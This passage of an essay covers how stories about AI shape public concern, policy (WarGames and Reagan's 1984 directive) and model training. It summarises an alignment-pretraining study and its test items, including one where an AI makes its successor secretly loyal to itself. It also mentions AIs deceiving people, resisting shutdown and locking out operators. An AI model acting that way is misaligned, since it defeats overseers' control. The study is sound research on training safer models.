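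Clearer Thinking's survey is an exception, because it included people ceding more and more control to AI as a separate concern. This ranked seventh of the 16 concerns, while AI-generated misinformation ranked first and superintelligence thirteenth. Many of the differences are too small to establish an exact order, but nothing in the results suggests that Americans worry less about a gradual loss of control than about a superintelligent machine. Some of the Hungarian students also mentioned gradual loss of control unprompted. One described machines doing everything while people sat at home with no purpose, as in the animated film *WALL-E*.

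None of these experiments shows how a story about slow exclusion affects its readers. A researcher could test this by giving two groups stories of equal length about the same town. In the first group's story, the software suddenly locks the engineers out of the waterworks. In the second group's story, the waterworks run perfectly while the last operators who can run the pumps by hand retire and a long contract fixes the software's targets. A third group would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then estimate the chance of such a town losing control of its water, and say how much they would pay each year to keep staff who could run the pumps by hand.

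The question about payment matters because the slow story might persuade people to take a cheap precaution without frightening them. Asking again after a few months would also matter, because most of these studies measured opinions soon after people had read or heard something, and a council might not vote on the staffing budget until the following spring.

### *WarGames* and a presidential directive

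Stories can affect policy through public opinion, but influencing a single powerful viewer may be enough. The usual example is *WarGames*, a film released in June 1983. In it, a teenager looking for computer games connects to a military computer and starts what he thinks is a simulation of nuclear war. The computer then tries to launch real missiles and locks its operators out. They are afraid to unplug it because the missile silos would register the loss of contact as an attack and launch anyway.

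According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David that month. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications.

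Reagan's question and Vessey's enquiries make it plausible that the film helped bring the subject to the top of the government. It is much less clear that the directive depended on the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had led a study of military computer security that produced a report in 1970. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter had issued a directive on protecting communications, which Reagan's directive replaced. The 1984 directive was also mainly about spying by foreign governments, a subject the film hardly touches.

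The film therefore seems more likely to have affected the timing of the policy than its content. Kaplan adds that the screenwriters consulted Ware while writing the script. If so, the president learned from a film about a weakness that experts had been describing for more than a decade. This supports the argument that stories can cure failures of imagination, although in this case the cure also depended on a general who could check whether the danger was real.

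### Stories in the training data of AI models

Stories about AI also end up in the text that developers use to train AI models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge quantities of text. Later training teaches it to act as a helpful assistant. Some researchers worry that if the text is full of AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, a model will be more likely to behave that way when it plays the part of an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

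Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters) on different text. They trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and text about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other. The documents included imitation research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots, so the study did not test the effect of fiction alone.

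The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions about imaginary situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They used another AI model to write the questions from books, articles and interviews about AI safety. In one question, based on the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor, the model had to choose between making its successor loyal to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own.

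| Text used for training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, to 51 per cent, in the situations they covered, and had no effect in the others. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 51 per cent rate does not show that the model had come to prefer misbehaviour.

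Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary text about AI contributes to misaligned answers. This does not show that frightening stories are responsible, because the filter, which flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, also removed most other writing about AI.

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. The effect also persisted after later training. When the researchers told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Training on the documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

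The effect of the bad examples was less consistent. After the later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest it may be easier to train a behaviour out of a model that has seen clear examples of it. But when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

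Choosing between two written answers is very different from running a company's servers, and a model may learn which answer sounds right without behaving any better when it carries out tasks. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the researchers could not afford to train several copies of each to see how much the results varied by chance.

These results give writers little reason to stop publishing warnings about AI, but they give developers a better reason to add examples of AI behaving well to training data. This worked even when researchers added the examples in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Many of the examples that worked still include the danger, with an AI system that considers deceiving people or resisting shutdown and then decides against it.
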